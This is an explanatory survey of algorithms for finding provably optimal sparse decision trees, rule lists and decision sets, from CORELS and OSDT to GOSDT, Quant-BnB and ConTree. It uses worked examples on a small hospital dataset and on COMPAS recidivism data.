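# Provably optimal sparse decision trees, rule lists and decision sets

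## The problem and the 2021 challenge

A sparse logical model is a classifier small enough for a person to read. It predicts with a few if-then conditions on named features such as age or blood pressure. Sparsity means small size, usually counted in leaves, rules or conditions. Such models suit tabular data, where each row is an example and each column a meaningful feature. Morgan and Sonquist published the first algorithm for growing decision trees in 1963. Most methods since then have looked for a good small model without guaranteeing that no better one exists. A group around the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin at Duke University listed ten grand challenges for the field in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The first is the full optimization of sparse logical models.

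### Trees, lists and sets

Suppose a hospital has records of 80 patients. Twenty took only drug A, twenty took only drug B, twenty took both and twenty took neither. Each drug works alone, but they cancel each other out when taken together, so the 40 patients who took exactly one drug recovered and the other 40 did not.

A decision tree asks one question at each internal node and makes a prediction at each leaf:

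```
drug A?
   yes -> drug B?   yes -> no recovery
                    no  -> recovery
   no  -> drug B?   yes -> recovery
                    no  -> no recovery
```

A rule list, also called a decision list, is an ordered series of rules in which the first rule that applies decides:

```
if drug A and drug B   then no recovery
else if drug A         then recovery
else if drug B         then recovery
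else                        no recovery
```

The order matters. With the second rule at the top, every patient on both drugs would get the wrong prediction.

A decision set has no order. It predicts "recovery" if at least one of its rules applies:

```
drug A and not drug B
drug B and not drug A
```

The tree can be turned into a list by writing the answers along each path that ends in "recovery" as a rule. The two rules here are "drug A and not drug B" and "drug B and not drug A", and a final "else no recovery" completes the list. The same two rules make up the decision set. Rivest introduced the list form in *Learning Decision Lists* (1987) and proved that any tree with at most k questions on each path can be converted into a list with at most k conditions per rule. However, some lists with k conditions per rule match no tree of depth k.

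### Why anyone wants them

Rudin is concerned with decisions about bail, parole and medical treatment, where a wrong prediction does serious harm and somebody needs to see how the model produced it. The usual example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) compares it with a rule list that the CORELS algorithm learned from data on Broward County, Florida. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everybody else.

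The rule list and COMPAS are similarly accurate on the Broward County data, but COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. People type those inputs into a survey, and Rudin points out that a 1% rate of typing errors would introduce errors into more than half of the surveys. If the errors are independent, about 73% of surveys would contain at least one, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs.

The common alternative is to keep the black box, a model that is secret or too complicated to follow, and fit a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin objects that a perfectly faithful explanation would make the black box unnecessary. Any less faithful explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the user does not know which ones.

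The accuracy claim is limited in scope. Broward County is one dataset, and Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks have an advantage on images, sound and text. They also acknowledge that accuracy almost always suffers when a model becomes extremely small. This is a good reason to care about optimization, since a model limited to five leaves should be the best one of that size.

### The objective

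For trees, Rudin and colleagues state the problem as

$$\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Loss}(f,z_i)\;+\;C\cdot(\text{number of leaves of } f)$$

where f ranges over decision trees and z_i is the i-th of n training examples. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the first term is the error rate on the training data. The user chooses C, the price of a leaf. At C = 0.01, an extra leaf has to remove at least one percentage point of training error to pay for itself. Many papers on the algorithms write λ for C. The formula treats every leaf as a cost to the reader, which is a convenient stand-in for interpretability and, as Rudin and colleagues themselves remark, not always a faithful one.

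With C = 0.05, the drug tree for the 80 patients makes no errors and has four leaves, so its objective is 0 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.20. Suppose the records also give ages. In each of the two groups that recovered, 12 of the 20 patients are under 50; in each of the other two groups, 8 are. A tree that splits only on whether a patient is under 50, and predicts recovery for the younger patients, makes 32 errors. Its objective is 32/80 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.50, much worse than the drug tree's, even though it has half as many leaves.

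### How greedy construction goes wrong

CART (Classification and Regression Trees, 1984) is the best-known greedy method. At the root, it tries every available split and keeps the one that leaves the two groups least mixed. It then repeats this within each new group, and finally prunes the tree from the bottom up. *Machine Learning Classic* (2016), a reposting of an early technical report by Breiman and Stone, describes the method's components: a splitting rule that generalizes Gini's index of diversity, a pruning criterion that penalizes errors and leaves, and cross-validation to set the size of the penalty. The pruning criterion closely resembles the objective above, but pruning chooses only among trimmed versions of the tree already grown.

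This works poorly on the 80 patients. The Gini index of a group in which a share p recovered is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.50 for the whole set. Splitting on drug A gives two groups of 40 with 20 recoveries each, so the index stays at 0.50, and splitting on drug B doesn't lower it either. Splitting on age gives 24 recoveries in one group and 16 in the other, which lowers the index to 0.48. CART therefore splits on age first.

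Within each age group, asking about either drug alone does not improve the predictions. A version of the program that splits only when there is an immediate gain stops there, with 32 errors. A version that keeps splitting has to ask both drug questions in both age groups. It ends with eight leaves, no errors and an objective of 0.40, double that of the drug tree. Pruning cannot fix this, because it removes splits from the bottom of the tree and the useless age question is at the top.

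Rudin and colleagues illustrate the same failure with Monk 2, an artificial puzzle from a comparison of learning algorithms at a 1991 summer school. *The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991) describes robots by six attributes, such as head shape and jacket color. A robot belongs to the class if exactly two of the six attributes take their first listed value. Of the 432 possible robots, 169 are training examples, and the test set contains all 432.

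CART produced a tree with 16 leaves, 75.74% training accuracy and 69.44% test accuracy. GOSDT, an exact algorithm from Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, produced a tree with 9 leaves, 81.07% training accuracy and 73.15% test accuracy. CART's tree has more errors and more leaves, so it is not optimal for any positive value of C.

Those test scores look less impressive against a baseline. Since 290 of the 432 robots are not in the class, a model that always answers "no" scores 67.1%. CART's tree, with 16 leaves, classifies ten more robots correctly than that model, and GOSDT's, with nine leaves, classifies 26 more. Trees are a poor fit for this puzzle, which resembles a parity problem. In the 1991 comparison, a neural network scored 100% on it, while the tree learner ID3 scored about 68%.

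Someone who had run only CART could not have worked this out. A score of 69% might mean that a small tree is the wrong kind of model, or that CART had built a bad one. On Monk 2 both were true. GOSDT's tree comes with a certificate of optimality, a proof that no tree has a lower objective at the chosen penalty, and that settles the second possibility. What error remains comes from the tree form, the penalty or the training sample. (A puzzle this awkward for trees says little about how far CART falls short on ordinary data.)

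Greedy methods are still standard. The *Decision Trees* user guide for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, warns that such algorithms cannot guarantee the globally optimal tree. It suggests training many trees on random samples and combining them, but the result is no longer a single tree that a person can read.

### What NP-completeness rules out

The usual excuse for greedy methods is the theorem in *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete* (Hyafil and Rivest, 1976). Given a set of objects and a set of yes-or-no tests, the task is to build a tree with one object at each leaf that identifies the objects with the fewest tests on average. NP-completeness means that anyone can quickly check whether a proposed tree keeps the average within a given limit, but a fast method for finding such trees in every case would also give fast methods for many other problems that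 no one has yet solved quickly. The proof translates one of those problems, exact cover by 3-sets, into a question about trees. *Optimum Binary Search Trees on the Hierarchical Memory Model* (2008) adds that the problem stays hard even when each test singles out just three objects.

Learning from labeled data differs slightly from identifying objects, because many examples share a label and the tree has to separate only the labels. It is also harder to approximate. *Approximating Optimal Decision Trees* (Adler and Heeringa, 2005) proved that for identifying n objects, a greedy algorithm always comes within a factor of ln(n) + 1 of the optimum. No fast algorithm can guarantee even that for the smallest tree that fits labeled examples, unless some widely held assumptions in complexity theory are false. A lecture from TU Dresden gives Haussler's proof that finding an error-free tree of bounded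 depth is NP-hard.

These results concern the worst case as problems grow, so they leave open whether a program can solve a particular hospital's dataset in a minute. In *The Influence of Dimensions on the Complexity of Computing Decision Trees*, Kobourov, Löffler and colleagues (2022) show how the difficulty depends on the number of features. Their algorithm finds the smallest error-free tree for n examples with d numeric features in time proportional to at most $n^{2d+1}d$. That is polynomial for any fixed d, but hardly practical, because the exponent of n is 5 for two features and 21 for ten. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can shrink the exponent by much.

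Their second algorithm takes time of order $(s^3d)^s\,n^{1+o(1)}$ if the tree has only s internal nodes, which is nearly linear in the number of examples. The combinatorial explosion comes from the number of features and the size of the tree, and a sparse model keeps the tree small by design.

### Searching without trying everything

An exact algorithm has to prove that no tree, out of an enormous number, is better than the one it returns. It tracks an upper bound, which is the objective of the best tree found so far, and a lower bound, which provably no tree can beat. The search ends when the difference between them, called the optimality gap, reaches zero. A user who stops GOSDT early still gets the gap, which is the most the objective could still improve.

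A short proof shows that no tree has a lower objective value on the 80 patients than the drug tree, which has a value of 0.20. With a penalty of 0.05 per leaf, any tree with four or more leaves has a value of at least 0.20, even if it makes no errors. The best trees with one, two and three leaves have values of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.40.

Branch and bound applies this reasoning to whole families of trees. The algorithm fixes part of a tree, computes a lower bound that holds for every way of completing it, and discards the family if that bound is no better than the best tree found so far.

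Dynamic programming solves each subproblem once and stores the answer. Asking about drug A and then drug B isolates the same 20 patients as asking in the opposite order, so the algorithm needs to find the best subtree for them only once. In Kobourov and colleagues' version, a group with a single label needs no splits. For any other group, the algorithm tries every feature and threshold, adds the stored answers for the two resulting groups, takes the smallest sum and adds one for the split itself.

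In mixed-integer programming (MIP), the researcher describes the tree with linear constraints on variables, some of which must be whole numbers, and a general-purpose solver does the search. The solver obtains lower bounds by temporarily letting those variables take fractional values. SAT solvers look for an assignment of true and false values that satisfies every clause in a logical formula. This suits data that a tree can fit without error, which Lin and colleagues note is rare in practice. A variant, MaxSAT, satisfies as many clauses as possible. In 2021 Rudin and colleagues judged the mathematical programming solvers less efficient than the best purpose-built algorithms.

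### The three questions

According to Rudin and colleagues, the best exact methods for decision trees in 2021 could handle thousands of examples and tens of binary features in a reasonable time, such as ten minutes, if the user set suitable limits on the tree's size.

Question 1.1 of the 2021 challenge is how to make the search for optimal sparse decision trees scale. The goal, which the paper called lofty, is to optimize a tree fully in the time CART takes to produce its non-optimal one. Running time often grew exponentially with the number of features, so the paper suggested theorems that would screen out useless features in advance. For the purpose-built algorithms, it suggested tighter lower bounds, a search order that reaches good trees early, and better storage and reuse of earlier computations.

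Question 1.2 is how to handle continuous variables efficiently. Many exact methods accepted only yes-or-no features, so the user first had to replace age with questions such as "over 50?", a step called binarization. If the user places a threshold between every two neighboring values, the best tree can still be found, but a column with 1,000 distinct values becomes 999 features, which makes the search much slower. Using fewer thresholds is faster but may exclude the best tree. Rudin and colleagues proposed trying to prove that some subset of the thresholds is always enough to get close to the optimum.

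Question 1.3 is about constraints. A greedy method chooses one split at a time and has no good way to enforce a requirement on the whole tree. Exact methods can enforce one, but doing so often takes more computing time. In a falling rule list, for example, the predicted probability must decrease from each rule to the next. This constraint leaves fewer lists to search but makes the optimization harder.

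Their worked example is a hospital that wants a tree for assigning treatments. It has to choose the age at which to split, then thresholds for blood pressure, weight and body mass index, and each added threshold enlarges the search. The staff may also want to identify the most urgent patients with the fewest questions, and their computer may then be unable to find the optimal tree.

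## The first algorithms to prove optimality, 2017–2020

Researchers have written decision trees as mathematical programs since the early 1990s, but general-purpose solvers could prove optimality only on small problems. Between 2017 and 2020, more compact formulations let these solvers handle slightly larger problems, and search algorithms written specifically for rule lists and trees handled much larger ones.

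### Trees as mixed-integer programs

Dimitris Bertsimas and Jack Dunn published a MIP formulation called Optimal Classification Trees (OCT) in 2017. The user sets a maximum depth. Yes-or-no variables record which feature each node tests, whether the node splits at all, which leaf each training row reaches and what each leaf predicts. Linear constraints ensure that every row reaches exactly one leaf and passes every test on the path to it. The solver minimizes the errors plus a penalty for each split.

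The main computational burden is recording which training row reaches which leaf. A tree of depth K has up to $2^K$ leaves, so R training rows need $R \cdot 2^K$ yes-or-no variables. Verwer and Zhang removed most of this burden in *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Using a Binary Linear Program Formulation* (2019). Their formulation, BinOCT, always builds a complete tree, in which every path from root to leaf contains exactly K questions.

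Take a tree with a single node that asks about drug A. For a patient r who took the drug, let $l_{r,1}$ and $l_{r,2}$ record whether r goes to the left or the right leaf, and let t be the node's setting. The constraints are

$$l_{r,1}+l_{r,2}=1,\qquad l_{r,1}+t\le 1,\qquad l_{r,2}-t\le 0.$$

If t is 1, the second constraint forces $l_{r,1}$ to 0 and the first then makes $l_{r,2}$ equal 1, so the patient goes right. If t is 0, the patient goes left. Once the solver has fixed t, the leaf variables can only be 0 or 1, so Verwer and Zhang could treat them as continuous variables, which are far easier for a solver. They also merged constraints. For 40 patients who took drug A, the single inequality $\sum_r l_{r,1}+40t\le 40$ replaces 40 separate ones, because t = 1 keeps all 40 patients out of the left leaf. They encoded numeric thresholds as in a binary search, where each yes-or-no variable halves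 the remaining range, so six variables are enough to pick one of 64 thresholds.

The saving is large on Statlog, a satellite dataset with 36 features and six classes. A depth-4 tree has 16 leaves, so with 2,217 training rows, one variable for each pair of row and leaf makes 35,472 variables. BinOCT has that many continuous variables but only 741 yes-or-no variables. Of those 741, 540 choose the features at the 15 nodes, 105 set the thresholds and 96 set the leaves' predictions.

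Verwer and Zhang gave the commercial solver CPLEX ten minutes per problem on 16 datasets, the largest with 4,601 rows. At depth 2 it found provably optimal trees on nine of them. At depth 4 it did so only on Iris and Wine, where the trees were obviously optimal because they made no training errors. On Spambase, a collection of emails, the solver ran out of time so early in its search that its depth-4 tree fit the training data worse than its depth-3 tree, at 84.8% against 86.1%. CART reached 91.6% at depth 4. Starting the solver from CART's tree gave 91.9%, only 0.3 points above CART alone.

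A better fit to the training data did not always mean better accuracy on new data. At depth 4 on Tic-Tac-Toe, BinOCT was more accurate than CART on the training data (85.2% vs. 84.4%) but less accurate on the test data (77.7% vs. 80.1%). Verwer and Zhang attribute this to overfitting, since BinOCT minimizes only errors and does not penalize extra leaves. BinOCT also skips thresholds between neighboring examples with the same label, a shortcut that Lin and colleagues later proved can exclude the best tree.

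### CORELS and the tree of prefixes

CORELS, which first appeared in 2017, runs its own branch-and-bound search and handles only rule lists. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues built it to minimize the training error plus λ for each rule, not counting the final "else" (*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, 2018). CORELS produced the three-rule Broward County list described earlier, which uses only age, sex and prior offenses.

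Before the search starts, a separate step collects the candidate conditions. In the main Broward County experiments, 13 yes-or-no features produced about 122 candidates, each combining at most two features. This step can safely drop any condition that covers less than a share λ of the training examples. Removing a rule from a list lowers the penalty by λ and can add errors only on the examples that the rule covered, so removing a rule that covers less than that share always improves the objective. This argument depends on the objective and fails for falling rule lists. The certificate covers every list that these candidates can form, but not lists with rules that combine three or more features.

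The search explores a tree of prefixes, where a prefix is the beginning of a rule list. The root is the empty prefix, and each branch adds one rule at the end. The first rule that applies to a person determines their prediction, so later rules cannot change the prediction for anyone the prefix covers. The fraction of the training data that the prefix misclassifies, plus λ for each rule in the prefix, is therefore a lower bound on the objective of every list that begins with that prefix.

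In the example of the 80 hospital patients, with λ = 0.05, the three-rule list about drugs A and B makes no errors and has an objective of 0.15. The rule "if under 50, then recovery" covers 40 patients, 16 of whom did not recover, so any list that begins with it has an objective of at least 16/80 + 0.05 = 0.25, whatever rules follow. Because this is higher than 0.15, CORELS discards every such list after looking at one rule.

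CORELS also shrinks its search by comparing different orders of the same rules. Ten rules can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, all of which cover the same people and leave the same people for later rules, but some orders make fewer errors than others. CORELS keeps a map that stores the best order found so far for each set of rules, and drops prefixes that contain the same rules in a worse order. With 1,000 candidate rules and lists of up to ten, this cuts the worst-case number of prefixes by a factor of about 360,000. Without the map, Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of a reasonable size.

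CORELS generally found the optimal list within seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes. The team measured accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. On the Broward County records, the lists were as accurate as COMPAS and random forests, which are more complex models that combine the votes of many trees.

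The lists were also fairly stable. Seven of the ten training sets gave the same three-rule list, except that its second rule covered ages 21–22 instead of 21–23. The other three added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offenses. When Angelino and colleagues offered race as a feature, no optimal list used it directly. They caution that such lists are predictive only and should not guide policy, because the lists do not describe causes or account for some mistakes being more harmful than others.

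### OSDT and the bounds for trees

A tree can grow at any leaf, whereas a rule list grows only at its end, so the search space for trees is far larger. With ten yes-or-no features, there are about 8 million rule lists of up to four rules with at most two conditions each, but about 56 trillion trees of depth up to four. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Hu, Rudin and Seltzer, 2019) adapted the methods of CORELS to this larger space in an algorithm known as OSDT.

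OSDT treats a tree as a set of leaves and marks each leaf as either fixed or open to further splitting. Fixed leaves play the part of the prefix in CORELS, because their errors can no longer change. For a tree with H leaves in all, the lower bound is

$$b = \text{error of the fixed leaves} + \lambda H,$$

where the error is a share of the whole training set. The formula leaves out errors in the open leaves, since further splits might remove them. Every tree that keeps the fixed leaves and splits only the open ones has an objective of at least b.

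Suppose that λ = 0.01, the best tree found so far has an objective of 0.20, and the fixed leaves of a three-leaf partial tree misclassify 16.5% of the data. The partial tree's bound is b = 0.165 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.195, so this tree could still improve on the best one if its open leaves misclassify less than 0.5% of the data. But any larger tree built from it has at least four leaves and therefore an objective of at least 0.205, so OSDT can discard all of those larger trees at once. This rule, called the one-step lookahead, applies whenever b + λ is no lower than the best objective.

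Contradictory data can rule out that last possibility. If two patients have identical features and only one of them recovered, every tree misclassifies one of them. OSDT counts these unavoidable errors in the open leaves and adds them to the bound. If they amount to 0.6% of the data in the example, the bound rises to 0.201, which eliminates the three-leaf tree too.

Under the minimum-support rule, OSDT never needs to split a group containing less than a share 2λ of the training examples. If the two leaves under such a split are merged, the new leaf predicts the majority label and misclassifies at most half the group, which is less than a share λ of the training examples. The merger therefore raises the error by less than λ. It also removes one leaf, which lowers the leaf penalty by exactly λ, so the tree without the split is better. With λ = 0.05 and 80 patients, OSDT never needs to split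 a group of fewer than eight.

When a split reduces the error by less than λ, OSDT requires that at least one of the two new leaves be split again. Discarding every such split would repeat CART's mistake with the two drugs, where the first question does not reduce the error until the second is asked.

To see which bounds mattered, the team switched them off one at a time on the COMPAS data from Broward County, with λ = 0.005:

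| Version of OSDT | Time to complete the search |
|---|---|
| All bounds | 14.7 seconds |
| Without minimum support | 17.1 seconds |
| Without the minimum gain per split | 30.2 seconds |
| Without the minimum of correct predictions per leaf | 31.8 seconds |
| Without one-step lookahead | 31,721 seconds (almost nine hours) |
| Without the bound from contradictory examples | unfinished; out of memory after more than three hours |

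Lookahead made the search about 2,158 times faster, while minimum support saved only a few seconds. These results come from one dataset at one penalty, but the differences are too large to be timing noise. The full version found the best tree after about one second and spent the remaining time proving that nothing better existed, so someone who didn't need the proof could have stopped much sooner.

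Both CORELS and OSDT can order their search by a score called curiosity, which is a candidate's lower bound divided by the share of the data that its fixed part covers. The lowest scores go first. Of two partial trees with equal bounds, the one that covers more data goes first because it has less data left on which to make mistakes. In OSDT, ordering by curiosity instead of by the objective halved the running time and cut memory use to a quarter.

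### How OSDT compared with BinOCT and CART

Hu and colleagues compared the three methods on seven datasets. On Tic-Tac-Toe, with eight leaves each, BinOCT's tree had 76.7% training accuracy and OSDT's had 82.9%. On Monk 1, a robot puzzle from the same 1991 collection as Monk 2, BinOCT's tree scored 91.1% and had two useless splits, while OSDT's scored 100%.

BinOCT, however, solved a more restricted problem, because it considered only complete trees. A tree with eight leaves can take 429 shapes, only one of which is complete, so the best complete tree can still be less accurate than a tree of another shape. These accuracy gaps are due more to the restriction on shape than to the quality of either search.

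To compare speed more fairly, Hu and colleagues added to BinOCT a penalty for each nonempty leaf, which let it represent the same trees as OSDT. The two methods then produced identical trees on Monk 1. The team reports that OSDT completed its search in 3.4 seconds, while BinOCT's solver was still running after an hour.

They also found that the trees from other methods were often optimal or close to it. On such data, a simpler program could have given the user the same tree, but without the certificate the user would not know it was optimal. In cross-validation, trees with higher training accuracy at a given size tended to have higher test accuracy, but in some cases all the methods did equally well.

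### DL8.5 and GOSDT

OSDT searches over whole trees, and the same subtree can appear in many of them. Dynamic programming avoids solving that subtree again. The DL8 algorithm applied this idea to decision trees in 2007, but it stored so many partial results that its inventors warned about running out of memory. DL8.5, which Siegfried Nijssen and co-authors published in 2020, added branch and bound. It limits how many errors each subtree may make if the whole tree is to beat the best one so far, and it abandons a subproblem that cannot meet its limit.

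GOSDT, from the same year, also combines stored subproblems with bounds, but it labels each subproblem by the training examples it contains, whereas DL8.5 uses the conditions that lead to it, such as "drug A, drug B, over 50". Suppose the only 51-year-old among the 80 patients took neither drug. Among the patients who took both drugs, "over 50" and "over 51" then select the same people, so DL8.5 stores two subproblems where GOSDT stores one. This is common when numeric features produce many neighboring thresholds. GOSDT's labels are longer, however, because they use one bit for every training example instead of a handful of conditions.

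Questions that almost always give the same answer also help narrow the search. In the full dataset, the two age questions disagree about one patient out of 80. Swapping one for the other at the top of a tree can therefore change the best achievable objective by at most 1/80, or 0.0125. If no tree starting with "over 50" gets below 0.23, then no tree starting with "over 51" gets below 0.2175, and a known tree with an objective of 0.20 rules out both. Angelino and colleagues had proved a version of this bound for rule lists but did not use it in their program. Lin and colleagues say that checking it too often takes more time than it saves. GOSDT uses an incremental version that is fast enough to apply during the search.

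The two algorithms also work through their subproblems in different orders. DL8.5 uses depth-first recursion, so it finishes each subproblem before returning to the parent. If it chooses a poor split early, it may spend a long time below that split before trying a better one. GOSDT keeps subproblems in a priority queue and records their dependencies in a graph. It can leave a subproblem unfinished, move to a more promising one and run separate parts on different processor threads. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) still lists GOSDT among the branch-and-bound methods that it calls the fastest contemporary ones.

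CORELS and OSDT optimize accuracy with a penalty for size, and DL8.5 in its standard form minimizes training errors. Accuracy is a poor target when one outcome is rare. Angelino and colleagues also tested CORELS on New York police records of people whom officers stopped and searched on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Officers found one in only 3.3% of cases, so a model that always predicts "no weapon" is 96.7% accurate and useless. (The team worked around this by resampling the training data.)

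GOSDT lets the user choose a different objective. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two classes, so the "no weapon" model scores 50%. The F-score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds). AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half.

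Computing AUC usually requires comparing every positive example with every negative one, but this is easy for a small tree because all the examples in a leaf are tied. If a tree splits the 80 patients only by age, its younger leaf has 24 patients who recovered and 16 who did not, and its older leaf has 16 and 24. Of the 40 × 40 = 1,600 pairs, the tree ranks 576 correctly and ties 768. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (576 + 384)/1,600 = 0.60. For an unfinished tree, GOSDT gets a bound by assuming that further splits will separate the open leaves perfectly, with all their positive examples at the top of the ranking and all their negative ones at the bottom.

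Not all of these extra objectives benefit from dynamic programming. Errors add up across a tree, so the algorithm can find the best left subtree without knowing what happens on the right. This doesn't work for the F-score, because the effect of one more false positive depends on the counts in all the other leaves, or for AUC, which depends on how leaves in different parts of the tree rank against one another. For these objectives, Lin and colleagues provide a separate variant that works more like OSDT. Their reported speedup of several orders of magnitude applies only to objectives that add up across leaves, such as plain and weighted accuracy.

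## Larger datasets and numeric features, 2021–2026

Turning every threshold into a yes-or-no feature quickly becomes impractical. The Dry Bean dataset, which describes 13,611 beans by 16 measurements, would need 211,343 such features (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025, *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data*).

Mazumder, Meng and Wang (2022), in *Quant-BnB*, estimate how numeric features affect the work of an exhaustive search. For n examples, p features and depth d, the work grows as $np^d$ if the features are binary and as $n^dp^d$ if every numeric value is distinct. With 10,000 examples, ten features and depth three, this gives $10^7$ steps for binary features and $10^{15}$ for numeric ones.

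### Why skipping thresholds can lose the best tree

BinOCT and DL8.5 both use bucketization, which skips thresholds between neighboring examples with the same label. This is harmless for the last split on a path. Higher up, it can rule out the optimal tree, because a split may need to separate two examples with the same label so that different splits can follow for each.

Suppose drug A works only in patients under 45 and drug B only in older ones, so the best first split is at age 45. Bucketization removes that threshold if the 44-year-old and the 46-year-old in the data both recovered.

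The dataset that Lin and colleagues constructed for their proof has two numeric features. The best tree has 93.5% training accuracy with all thresholds available and 92.2% after bucketization. BinOCT, DL8.5 and GOSDT all produced the same figures, so the drop in accuracy comes from the missing thresholds rather than from a failure to find the best tree.

A cruder method keeps about ten thresholds per feature, spaced so that similar numbers of examples fall between them. Brita and colleagues found that optimal depth-three trees built this way were on average 0.7 percentage points less accurate on test data than optimal trees with every threshold available. The difference was 2.2 points on the Dry Bean dataset. On a small raisin dataset, the trees built with fewer available thresholds were slightly more accurate.

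### Discarding whole intervals

Quant-BnB works directly on numeric values. For example, a depth-two tree might first split on age, at a threshold between 40 and 60. Wherever the threshold falls, patients under 40 go left and patients over 60 go right. If even the best second split leaves at least six errors among the patients under 40, and at least five among those over 60, every such tree makes at least 11 errors, however it classifies the patients in between. If Quant-BnB has already found a tree with ten errors, it can discard all those thresholds at once.

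If the bound is too weak, Quant-BnB cuts the interval into smaller ones and tries again. It also evaluates trees at the cut points, and may find one better than the best so far. A tighter bound also counts the unavoidable errors among the patients in the middle, but the tightest bounds take too long to compute. On Avila, a dataset on medieval scribes' handwriting, the search took 4.5 seconds with a moderately tight bound and 519 seconds with exact values.

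Mazumder and colleagues tested Quant-BnB on 16 classification datasets with 720 to 196,045 training rows. It found the optimal depth-two tree for every dataset in under five seconds. At depth three it solved 15 of the 16 within four hours, although the Avila dataset took 70 minutes and a dataset of pulsar candidates took almost three hours. The researchers recommend Quant-BnB only for trees up to depth three.

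ConTree, the algorithm of Brita and colleagues, uses the result for one threshold to rule out others nearby. Suppose the best tree that splits at age 50 makes 30 errors, and the best tree found so far makes 20. Moving the threshold to 52 sends a few patients to the other side of the split, and each of them can reduce the error count by at most one. Any threshold that moves ten patients or fewer still gives at least 20 errors, so ConTree skips it. GOSDT uses a similar bound but has to compare two sets of examples to apply it, whereas ConTree keeps the values sorted and counts the examples that moved by subtracting two positions.

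ConTree also combines results from pairs of thresholds it has already solved. For example, the left-side errors at age 40 plus the right-side errors at age 60 are a lower bound on the total errors at every threshold in between, much as in Quant-BnB. At depth two, this rule alone eliminated 99.6% of the thresholds that ConTree would otherwise have evaluated.

### The last two levels of the tree

Much of the remaining speed comes from a special routine for subtrees of depth two. Emir Demirović and co-authors introduced one in MurTree, a dynamic programming algorithm published in 2022. The routine counts how often pairs of features occur together and calculates the contents of all four leaves by subtraction.

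In the earlier example of 80 patients, 40 recovered. Of those 40, 20 took drug A, 20 took drug B and none took both. Subtraction then gives 20 who took only A, 20 who took only B and none who took neither. The same subtraction for the patients who did not recover gives 20 who took both drugs and 20 who took neither. The algorithm thus calculates that the drug tree makes no errors without dividing the data.

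The table of pairs grows with the square of the number of binary features. With one feature per threshold, the Dry Bean dataset would need more than 22 billion pairs. ConTree avoids the table by fixing the subtree's top question and going through the examples sorted by a second feature. It moves one example at a time from one leaf to the other and updates the counts, so a single pass covers every threshold of that feature. This routine made depth-two searches about 320 times faster on average and cut the time on the pulsar data from 929 seconds to 0.2 seconds.

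At depth three, ConTree was on average 63 times faster than Quant-BnB and solved all 16 datasets, the slowest in 136 seconds. With a four-hour limit, it solved 12 datasets at depth four, eight at depth five and seven at depth six. The eight solved at depth five were the easy ones, since their trees all had training accuracy above 95%. ConTree could not finish Dry Bean at depth five or six. The best tree it found in four hours was 92.4% accurate at depth five but only 73.7% at depth six, even though any depth-five tree is also allowed at depth six.

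Accepting a small optimality gap can save a lot of time. On the pulsar data at depth four, ConTree did not finish in four hours, but it took only 191 seconds to find a tree provably within one percentage point of the best training accuracy.

General-purpose solvers are much slower than specialized algorithms on numeric data. Brita and colleagues gave three solver-based methods four hours per dataset to find optimal trees of depth two, which took ConTree at most 0.3 seconds. The original OCT formulation proved optimality on none of the 16 datasets, and RS-OCT, a MIP method from 2022, did so on two. A SAT method from 2023 solved eight, the largest of which had 8,143 rows. Solvers remain useful because they can accommodate many different objectives and constraints.

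### Guessing with a reference ensemble

Another approach is to identify the important thresholds before the search begins. In *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*, McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021) first train a boosted ensemble, a black-box model that adds up the predictions of many small trees. They collect every threshold the ensemble uses, then repeatedly remove the least important one and retrain until training performance drops. The exact search then considers only the remaining thresholds.

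The guarantee is relative to the ensemble. Suppose the ensemble misclassifies 10% of the training data, and a single tree with 12 leaves makes the same predictions as the trimmed ensemble. With λ = 0.005, the best tree on the remaining thresholds has an objective of at most 0.10 + 12 × 0.005 = 0.16. If reproducing the ensemble takes 100 leaves, the limit is 0.60, which is too high to be useful. The theorem doesn't bound the gap between this tree and the best one with all thresholds available.

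The ensemble can also supply lower bounds. If it misclassifies three patients in some group, the algorithm assumes that no subtree makes fewer than three errors there, which lets it discard more candidates and stop sooner. This assumption may be false, but the resulting objective exceeds the optimum by at most the share of training examples that the ensemble gets wrong and the optimal tree gets right. If there are eight such patients among 1,000, the objective is at most 0.008 too high. Counting those patients requires the optimal tree, so this guarantee is weaker than a certificate of optimality.

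A third guess limits the tree's depth. In theory, a single tree of depth 11 is enough to match the complexity of an ensemble of ten depth-three trees. The bound is conservative, and most experiments used depth limits of five or less.

McTavish and colleagues ran GOSDT and DL8.5 on seven datasets with a depth limit of five, allowing 30 minutes and 125 GB of memory. With every threshold included, all the runs reached the time or memory limit. Guessing thresholds made the search orders of magnitude faster, with little change in accuracy where a comparison was possible. On one split of the COMPAS data, GOSDT with all three guesses took 35 seconds to find a nine-leaf tree with 69.6% test accuracy.

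ConTree later made it possible to measure how much guessing thresholds reduced accuracy. At depth three, trees restricted to guessed thresholds were on average 1.0 percentage point less accurate on test data than trees with every threshold available. The largest drop was on the Dry Bean dataset, where guessing kept 194 of 211,343 thresholds and test accuracy was 79.9% instead of 86.8%. On several other datasets, the results were practically the same.

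### The order of the search

Two algorithms with the same bounds can take very different times if they search in different orders, because finding a good tree early helps an algorithm discard others. MurTree and ConTree, like DL8.5, search depth first, which uses less memory than GOSDT's best-first queue.

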